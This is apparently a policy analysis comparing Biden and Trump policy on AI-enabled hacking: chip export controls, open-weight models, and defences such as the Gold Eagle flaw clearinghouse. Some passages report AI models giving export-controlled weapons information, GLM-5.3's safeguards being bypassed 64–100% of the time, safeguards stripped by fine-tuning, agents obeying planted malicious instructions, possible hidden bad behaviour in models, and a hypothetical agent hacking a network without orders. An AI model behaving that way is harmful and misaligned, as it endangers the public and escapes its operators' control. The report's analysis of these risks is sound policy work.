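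A foreign government that can use a closed model may not need a copy of it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about weapons and other military equipment. Every model produced information that export rules would probably control in at least one category, even though the testers did not try to get around any safeguards. The test did not cover hacking, but the legal problem is the same. A developer may be liable for an answer sent abroad even if the user tricked the model, and the developer often can't tell where the user is. The State Department and BIS had issued no authoritative guidance on this.

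### Buying chips

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the controls in each of the next two years. From 17 November 2023, it also required a licence to sell these chips to companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule would then have extended licensing to the whole world.

Trump both loosened and tightened controls. On 15 January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications for licences to sell China certain commercially available chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sellers had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States, have an independent American party test the chips, and guard against misuse by customers and through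 remote access.

The informal end of the Diffusion Rule also gave exporters reason to wonder whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese subsidiaries still applied. In January 2025, Biden's officials had moved that requirement into a new part of the regulations as one piece of the worldwide system, which Trump's officials later announced they would not enforce. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors.

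BIS answered in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributed the ambiguity to the way officials had rolled back the Diffusion Rule. The ambiguity had lasted just over a year, and BIS could have avoided it by publishing a short formal repeal in May 2025 that restored the old requirement.

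In its rule of 19 November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that the chips would end up with Chinese companies. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. The requirement revives part of the approach of Biden's Diffusion Rule, which would have covered most of the world.

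### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy American chips can rent time on them in someone else's data centre. BIS had allowed this since 2009, under the same advisory opinions that complicated its case against Anthropic. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which exporting the chips required a licence.

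The Biden administration tried to deal with rented computing overseas through its unfinished cloud rules and the Diffusion Rule's conditions for data centres, but it didn't have time to enforce either. Trump's November 2026 rule was the first American control in force that dealt directly with such rentals.

BIS formally kept its old advice and controlled the chips. Anyone who sends advanced chips to an overseas data centre now needs a licence if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. BIS gave centres that already had such customers 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users are exempt.

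This is a sounder legal basis than the one behind the June letter to Anthropic, because nobody disputes that shipping a chip is an export. But the rule does not appear to stop a data centre in the United States from renting chips to a Chinese company, because those chips have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act, if it became law, might allow BIS to close that gap.

The limit on rented computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The limit equals about 760 advanced chips, using the conversion the Biden White House gave for its own rule. At the 16-bit precision often used in training, these would perform

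12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

At a full speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than four years, so nobody could train a frontier model below the limit in a useful time.

Attackers could still run a finished model, since 760 chips can run many hacking agents at once. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a customer could rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected ones. That would be impractical for training, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but easy for agents that work separately. The rule is therefore better at slowing the development of new Chinese models than at stopping attacks with existing ones.

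BIS listed "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" among its reasons for the Trump administration's rule, along with weapons, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Hacking was thus about as prominent a reason for this rule as it had been for Biden's.

BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Treasury had already gained the lead on AI-related software flaws in June, so its role in the rule is further evidence of its growing influence over AI security.

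### How much delay do the controls buy?

Critics argue that export controls only delay China. That is probably true, so the value of the controls depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

CAISI's tests suggest that the best models have a short but useful lead of roughly four to eight months over DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK institute estimates, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader can.

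The controls don't account for the whole gap, because American developers also have more money and started earlier. Without controls, the gap might have been two months or six. Distillation and rented chips have probably made it smaller than it would have been if the controls had worked as intended.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), from The Business Times, provides some more direct evidence. Its unnamed sources said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips overseas. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall about six months further behind every year. That would be a large effect, but it is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access. BIS will consider licences case by case, so the real effect could be much smaller.

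A delay of several months gives a software maker enough time to search its own code with the best American model and fix what it finds, but it is often too short for a hospital or water plant to install all the fixes. The controls are more useful if the government also helps such organisations use the time. The controls do not protect against someone who misuses an American model directly, as the group Anthropic caught in 2025 did.

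### Talks with China

Both presidents also talked to China about AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first government talks devoted to AI risks. The White House reported that the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, but announced no agreement. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

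Trump's talks with China produced more formal arrangements. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

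None of the commitments made public under either president deals specifically with hacking. This is unsurprising, since the United States and China hack each other for intelligence and neither wants to give up a tool that makes this easier. The incident channel could still help if an AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, because American officials could use it to explain what happened before China treated the break-in as a deliberate attack. But China would have to believe them, and either government could use the same excuse for an attack it had ordered.

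## What did each administration do about models anyone can download?

Neither administration restricted open-weight models. Biden's officials studied them and advised the government to wait for better evidence. Trump's officials promoted American open models in 2025 and left open models out of their August 2026 testing framework. Within weeks, a Chinese company published a model that could build exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

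### Why open models are harder to control

A developer cannot take back published weights, because people who have downloaded the file can pass it on even if a website deletes it. The French company Mistral AI released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples. The computing power needed to do this to one of the strongest open models costs a few thousand dollars, according to a report by two committee chairmen that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer can then repair those safeguards for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

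An open model runs on machines the user owns or rents, so its developer can't see what people do with it. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers sent their requests through its servers. If they had used an open model, only the victims or their security firms could have noticed it.

The same features make open models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Academics can study the weights and test ways to make models safer, and small companies can adapt a model without paying for every request.

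Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models. It turned to GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such safeguards often can't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

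### Biden's inquiry

In section 4.6 of Order 14110, Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. The order cites "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the consultation, received 332 comments, and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

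NTIA based its analysis on "marginal" risk, the extra risk that comes from making weights public. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater for open models than for closed models of the same kind.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

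Under the second condition, for example, officials should not restrict a model for giving advice anyone could find with a search engine. NTIA added the third condition because a restriction does little about weights people already have. But it warned that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to release another.

NTIA concluded that the marginal risk from hacking was "unclear" and probably depended on the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It noted that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details. But hacking tools had been getting easier to use for years, and many were free. NTIA thought that in the near term open models might help attackers most with deceptive messages, rather than with finding and exploiting flaws.

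That was a reasonable conclusion in July 2024. Even the closed models that American and British testers examined later that year could not solve the harder hacking puzzles.

NTIA decided that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but did not rule them out for the future. It told the government to gather evidence, set thresholds for action and be ready to limit access if the risks grew. Its fact sheet, NTIA (2024), applied the advice against restrictions only to "currently available systems". NTIA also recommended measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones.

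NTIA also noted that this approach might prove a model dangerous only after people had downloaded it, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. A threshold set in advance would have helped, but Biden's officials are not known to have published one before they left office six months later. Their January 2025 export control on model weights exempted open models.

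### Trump's support for American open models

Trump's Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "supportive environment" for open models. It said that such models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that American ones should lead. It recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and having NTIA encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

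This partly continued earlier policy, since NTIA had also supported wide access in 2024. But unlike NTIA, the plan did not advise preparing thresholds for restricting open models.

The promotion has achieved little so far. Sixteen months later, the two House chairmen found that the United States still had no open model that could compete with Chinese ones on both price and performance. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

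### Do the order and the framework cover open models?

Trump's Order 14409 can cover open models because it selects models by their hacking ability, and its text in the Federal Register does not mention open or closed weights. Its clause against compulsory licensing also applies to the "publication" and "distribution" of models, which would include posting weights online.

The unpublished August framework exempts open models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Axios reported that by mid-August the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

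The White House has not explained the exemption. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part in the August meetings, Axios reported, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. These meetings show that Nvidia had access to decision-makers, but not that it persuaded them to grant the exemption.

A simpler explanation is that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the American government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

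Even so, the exemption is hard to defend, because review before release matters more for open models. If officials find a problem a month after launch, the developer of a closed model can still fix it or switch it off, but the developer of an open model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The exemption matters little while the strongest open models are Chinese. It would matter much more if an American company published a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, though CAISI could still offer to test that model under a separate agreement.

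### How far behind are open models?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open and closed models by matching an open model to a closed one with similar hacking ability and comparing their release dates. Its results for GLM-5.2 varied by type of test. The table also includes Anthropic's comparison for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Kind of test | Gap |
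| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Single hacking skills | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Long attacks on practice networks | 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Building complete exploits | About 5 months |

The institute had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones. So open models are catching up, but they still take longer to match closed ones at sustained attacks than at separate tasks.

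Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The testing period resembled the trusted-partner stage in Trump's order, except that it ended in a release nobody could reverse. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model. It also offered to scan open-source software for flaws.

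CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's finding supports their view of the model's abilities. The bypass rates matter mostly for unskilled attackers, since a skilled one can remove the safeguards altogether.

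The two House chairmen concluded that officials can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. A gap of about five months is close to six, so the better reason for concern is that a model that far behind can now build working exploits by itself, which no model could do when NTIA wrote its report.

GLM-5.3 probably meets all three of NTIA's conditions. It is easier to misuse than a protected closed model, it can do things that older tools and small models cannot, and it was more capable than the open models already available. But its release also changed how the test applies to the next model, because an equally capable one from an American company would add little risk now that attackers have GLM-5.3. Officials who relied on the third condition alone could approve a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the one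 before.

### Who uses Chinese open models?

At least seven Chinese developers release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026). A congressional advisory body found that low prices have put these models at the top of worldwide usage rankings, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

Some people who use open models are criminals. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, attributed the break-ins to a Chinese open-source security testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. CAISI had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2, so attackers may not need the best open model to do serious damage. British officials reached a similar conclusion about the attacks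 they saw that autumn, most of which exploited old weaknesses.

Most of the House report is about legitimate users. Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar opened their investigation in April and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's customer service assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day using adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on American infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

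Running a model on American servers can keep customers' data out of China, but the model's developers may still have trained it to behave badly in rare situations, which the chairmen warned ordinary tests may miss. CAISI had already found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were unusually likely to obey malicious instructions planted by outsiders. This weakness is a more immediate worry than deliberate sabotage, because any criminal could exploit it.

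The chairmen also worried about dependence. They compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison holds only partly, because a company that already has a model's weights can keep using them even if China stops publishing new ones, and it can switch to another model without replacing hardware. But models can be harder to trace than equipment, since a supplier can adapt and rename one before building it into a product.

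The report makes twelve recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban could protect the government's suppliers from hidden flaws in those models, but it would not stop criminals from downloading them.

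### What the law allows

Any American rule against publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because no person writes them or can read them as an argument, though researchers learn from studying them.

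Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Censors had to decide quickly and go promptly to court to justify a ban, and the government bore the burden of proof. An AI rule with similar protections would differ greatly from the June letter to Anthropic, which came without written reasons.

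In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open models. A rule based on what a model can do, such as write exploits, would have a better chance than one based on the ideas it expresses.

American export rules exempt published material, and posting something online for anyone to download is enough to qualify. It is less clear whether the Commerce Department could stop an American developer from posting weights for the first time, and trying to would immediately raise the free-speech question. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can still work at certain points in the process, but cannot restore developers' control over weights they have published.

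The strongest open models now come from China, where American officials cannot stop a company from publishing. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 even though the Commerce Department had already put the company on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. Chip controls may slow Zhipu's work on its next model, but they don't affect the one it has already released.

Cloud companies could also help control the use of downloadable models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. That is too much for an ordinary personal computer but fits on a server with eight data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each. Many attackers would have to rent such a server, and a cloud company could check who they were and close their accounts. But foreign providers might not cooperate, and smaller models can run on cheaper machines.

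### Is there still a point in controlling closed models?

Critics argue that controls on closed American models achieve little once an open model can do the same things, which is largely true for any given level of ability. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public in October 2026 would have done little to stop a capable attacker from building exploits, because the open model GLM-5.3 was available by then.

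But the argument leaves out what defenders can do before the open model arrives. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, though the figure comes from Anthropic, which ran the programme. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April without strong safeguards, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time.

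The argument also assumes that controls on closed models don't affect how fast open models improve. The House chairmen believe that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the answers of American models. If they are right, limiting those answers also slows the open models. GLM-5.3 fits this view poorly, because Z.ai matched Mythos Preview within about five months even though Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners. Z.ai may have trained on the answers of other American models, or may not have needed them.

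Controls do hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found. If American models refuse to help legitimate investigators, they will turn to open Chinese models, while attackers who already use such models are unaffected. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this problem by giving verified defenders access to less restricted models, but this only helps the organisations they accept.

The controls on closed models are therefore still useful, but only for months. A 30-day government review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of their four-to-seven-month lead over open models. If the lead shrank to one month, the review could use up all the time trusted partners now have to repair their software before attackers get an equally capable open model.

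## How did each administration strengthen cyber defences?

A well-maintained system is harder to break into, whichever model the attacker uses. Biden tried to improve American systems through research, pilot projects and security conditions for companies that sell software to the government. Trump cancelled several of these measures in June 2025. A year later, after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, he ordered faster patching and a national clearinghouse for software flaws.

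### Early trials under Biden

In section 4.3 of Order 14110, Biden gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find and help fix flaws in government software. CISA, which ran the Homeland Security pilot, concluded in July 2024 that AI worked best as an addition to existing scanning tools, and that some products took analysts a long time to learn for little gain.

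CISA also published a plan for its work on AI in November 2023, and in June 2024 it rehearsed with technology companies how to respond to an AI-related security incident. Section 4.3 also required the Treasury to report on AI-related security risks at banks. The Treasury published the report in March 2024, two years before Bessent warned bank chiefs about Mythos.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI for cyber defence through a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. It announced the contest in August 2023, under Biden, and held the final in August 2025, under Trump.

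Each team built an automated system that combined language models with older tools for testing code. DARPA planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. A system had to find a flaw, produce an input that triggered it, and write a patch that fixed it without breaking the program. The teams could not help their systems once a round began.

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, roughly what a specialist might charge for an hour or two.

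The 18 real flaws are better evidence of the systems' ability than the 54 planted ones, because a flaw planted for a contest may be easier to spot than one that experienced programmers have overlooked for years. The patches matter at least as much, since most government tests of AI models measure how well the models break into software rather than how well they repair it. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, so any software maker or attacker could use them.

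### Biden's last cybersecurity order

On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). It mainly covered ordinary security, such as encrypting government email, but it had important provisions on software suppliers and AI.

Under an order Biden signed in 2021, federal agencies were to buy software only from companies that formally declared they had developed it securely. In Order 14144, Biden said some of these companies still did not fix well-known flaws, so he wanted suppliers to send CISA evidence along with their declarations. CISA would check a sample, and the National Cyber Director would publish the results, naming the companies and the software versions. Biden encouraged the director to refer declarations that failed the check to the Attorney General.

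Section 6 of Order 14144 dealt with AI. It called for:

- a Defense Department programme to use advanced AI models for cyber defence, within 270 days
- a pilot project on protecting the energy sector with AI, which could include finding flaws and managing patches automatically, within 180 days of the end of the AI Cyber Challenge
- more research on the security of AI-written code and on recovering from incidents that involve AI systems
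- procedures for tracking flaws in AI software alongside other flaws

### What Trump kept and what he cut

In June 2025, Trump amended Order 14144 rather than revoking it. Executive Order 14306, which made the changes, is a list of deletions and replacements (Federal Register, 2025).

| Provision | Order 14144 as Biden signed it | After Trump's changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks on software suppliers' declarations | CISA checks a sample and the government publishes the results | Cut |
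| NIST guidance on secure software | NIST updates it, and parts become conditions for suppliers | Guidance kept, conditions cut |
| Minimum security practices for federal contractors | NIST defines them and procurement rules require them | Cut |
| Defense Department programme on AI for cyber defence | Due within 270 days | Cut |
| Energy sector pilot | Due after the AI Cyber Challenge | Cut |
| Data for research on cyber defence | Fund new data and share existing data | Share existing data by 1 November 2025 |
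| Tracking of flaws in AI software | Due within 150 days | Kept, due by 1 November 2025 |
| CISA's searches for intruders on civilian agencies' networks | Expanded | Kept |

Trump also cut the section on digital identity documents. He kept a government list of products that support encryption able to withstand quantum computers, but removed the instruction to require such encryption when buying them.

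The White House argued that the checks on suppliers rewarded paperwork over real investment in security. The criticism has some merit, because a company can fill in a form correctly and still sell insecure software. But Trump kept the 2021 order on declarations and cut the plan to verify them, which was the part most likely to change suppliers' behaviour.

The paperwork argument also does not explain the cuts to the AI section, since neither the Defense Department programme nor the energy pilot placed any requirements on software suppliers. Under Biden's timetable, the Defense Department programme would have been in place by 13 October 2025 and the energy pilot would have begun by early February 2026, both before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biden's officials often finished such tasks late, and agencies could still use AI for defence without an order, but the cuts probably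 deprived the government of some practice that would have been useful in spring 2026.

### A proposed centre and a short strategy

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the Trump administration proposed a centre for sharing AI threat information, similar to the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that banks, power companies and other industries already had. The plan set no date for opening it.

Trump's National Cyber Strategy of March 2026 was only a few pages long. It set out six broad priorities, including modern federal networks, lighter regulation and the use of AI agents to defend networks, but gave agencies no deadlines. Biden's much longer strategy of 2023 proposed making software companies legally liable for carelessly made products, but Congress never enacted the idea. Trump also wanted better software, but he preferred to work with its makers rather than put pressure on them.

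### The tasks Trump set in June 2026

Section 2 of Order 14409 was more specific, and almost all its deadlines were 30 days away.

| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the defence of military and other national security systems first | 2 July | The order requires no public report |
| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies | 2 July | CISA issued one on 10 June |
| Help agencies, states and small operators of critical infrastructure get AI-based defences | 2 July | Trusted partners have early access to some models, but the government withholds their names |
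| Open a clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | The White House announced its launch on 14 July |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that find flaws | 2 July | The order requires no public report |
| Expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | The order requires no public report |

The third task, as printed in the Federal Register, lists "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples of operators that should get help, including access to covered frontier models "where appropriate". These are sensible choices because small organisations have few security staff. But officials drew trusted partners from AI companies' customer lists, and a rural hospital is less likely than a large bank to be on one. A hospital that did get access would also need someone who could use the model and fix the flaws it found.

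### Three days to fix the worst flaws

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets out which flaws civilian agencies should fix first. It combines and updates two earlier directives, one from Trump's first term and one from Biden's term. In its notice to agencies, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on systems that lack it.

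Agencies have to ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can people reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- How much control would a successful attack give?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop, because a patch does not remove an intruder. Agencies may fix lower-risk flaws later, such as one on an internal machine that nobody is known to have attacked.

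CISA said the directive reflected the priorities in Trump's order. It issued the directive only eight days after he signed the order, so it had probably been working on it for some time. CISA gave civilian agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new time limits, so it is too early to say whether they can keep to them.

The directive does not bind private companies, but those that sell cloud services to the government face some of the same requirements. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves these services, made matching rules on finding and fixing flaws compulsory by the same date. Trump's officials were using purchasing rules to make cloud companies repair flaws faster, a year after he cut Biden's security conditions for software suppliers.

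### How the clearinghouse handles a flaw

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, has a harder job because it deals with software the government neither owns nor maintains. The Treasury manages it with CISA and the Defense Department, and participation is voluntary. A White House official told reporters that the clearinghouse would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

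Officials have published little about its procedures, but the main steps are known:

1. A bank, agency or researcher runs a model on a program, and the model reports a possible flaw. The clearinghouse tries to stop its members from all scanning the same program.
2. The member sends the report to Gold Eagle, which checks that the flaw is real and merges duplicate reports.
3. Gold Eagle ranks the flaws by urgency. It passes selected ones to VINCE, a web platform at Carnegie Mellon University where a coordinator opens a case.
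4. The coordinator privately contacts the software's maker, and they agree when to make the flaw public.
5. The maker writes a patch, tests it and releases it.
6. The clearinghouse tells operators of critical infrastructure which patches matter most, and the operators install them. If a machine cannot take the patch, they look for another way to protect it.

*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, points out that VINCE has been in use since 2020 and that its operators have coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988. The new parts are the sorting of AI-generated reports and the involvement of several agencies. Finders can still report a flaw directly through VINCE, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

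### Why patching becomes the bottleneck

AI speeds up the first steps, such as finding flaws, much more than later ones, such as fixing them. Suppose AI tools find 200 real flaws a week in a group of open-source programs, and the volunteers who maintain those programs can fix 50. The backlog grows by 150 a week and reaches 1,500 after ten weeks. If a better model doubled discoveries to 400 a week, the backlog would grow by 3,500 in ten weeks. Attackers could find some of those flaws with a similar model.

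A clearinghouse that only sorts reports can ensure that the 50 flaws the volunteers fix each week are the most dangerous, but it cannot shrink this backlog. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. This depends on ranking the flaws correctly, and an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, as Mythos Preview did.

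AI can write patches too, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed. Someone who knows the program still has to check that a patch removes the flaw and does not break anything else, and many open-source projects have only a few such people. Every organisation that uses the software must then test and install the patch, which a bank may do overnight but a water company may have to delay until a planned shutdown.

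Patching delays already favour attackers. The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). AI can now produce an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on the disclosure of flaws, made a similar point when the clearinghouse opened. She warned in the company's *Gold Eagle* that a disclosure programme fails if the organisations behind it lack the capacity to fix what it finds. The clearinghouse itself also lacks capacity. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse relies on "existing authorities and resources", while Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon group could not afford enough analysts. Without more analysts,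 reports could wait weeks or months to be read.

### Does the country need Gold Eagle?

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was "no need for the government to step in here", because private companies were already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard had each launched a project to coordinate repairs. Moussouris was more positive and thought a clearinghouse could turn "AI noise into defensive signal" if it checked reports before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected.

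Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, thought the worry about false reports was out of date because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from invented ones. He saw more value in the government telling people about flaws and what to do about them. This is the best argument for Gold Eagle, since the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and a private project may not. It also supports concentrating on the last step, where delays are longest, rather than on more scanning.

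Critics also questioned putting the Treasury in charge. The department had useful contacts because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But Moussouris said it had neither the mission nor the long-standing relationships with researchers that CISA and the Carnegie Mellon group have.

The clearinghouse also depends on companies being willing to disclose flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending flaws to Gold Eagle. If hackers later used one of those flaws, the bank's submission would prove that it had known about the flaw.

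The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main legal protection for companies that share information about threats, shielding them from some lawsuits and from public disclosure. Congress let it lapse in September 2025, then revived it through short extensions. The law firm K&L Gates listed the latest extension as ending on 30 September 2026 and warned that the protections could lapse just as the clearinghouse was growing. It also doubted whether sending a report to a university platform would automatically count as sharing it with the government.

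Independent researchers have weaker protection because they rely on a policy that any administration can withdraw. Under that policy, issued in May 2022, the Justice Department does not prosecute people who look for security flaws in good faith. Researchers who use AI may be especially nervous, because section 4 of the June order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases of AI-assisted hacking.

Another objection is that a collection of unrepaired flaws is a valuable target for spies, and the Treasury's own security record added to this concern. In November, hackers hit systems at its financial crime bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The heads of four banking regulators then had to defend their own security before Congress, according to *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken,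 2026). The Treasury breach does not prove that Gold Eagle is insecure, since VINCE is at Carnegie Mellon, but companies will have noticed it when deciding whether to send their flaws to a Treasury-led programme.

The institute that runs VINCE must also disclose fully to its government sponsor, the Defense Department. That department includes the NSA, which can use unrepaired flaws, so a software maker would have good reason to ask who can read its reports.

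Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge. The White House said in July that it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws but gave no figures for how many it had received or how many the makers had fixed. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

### The cuts at CISA

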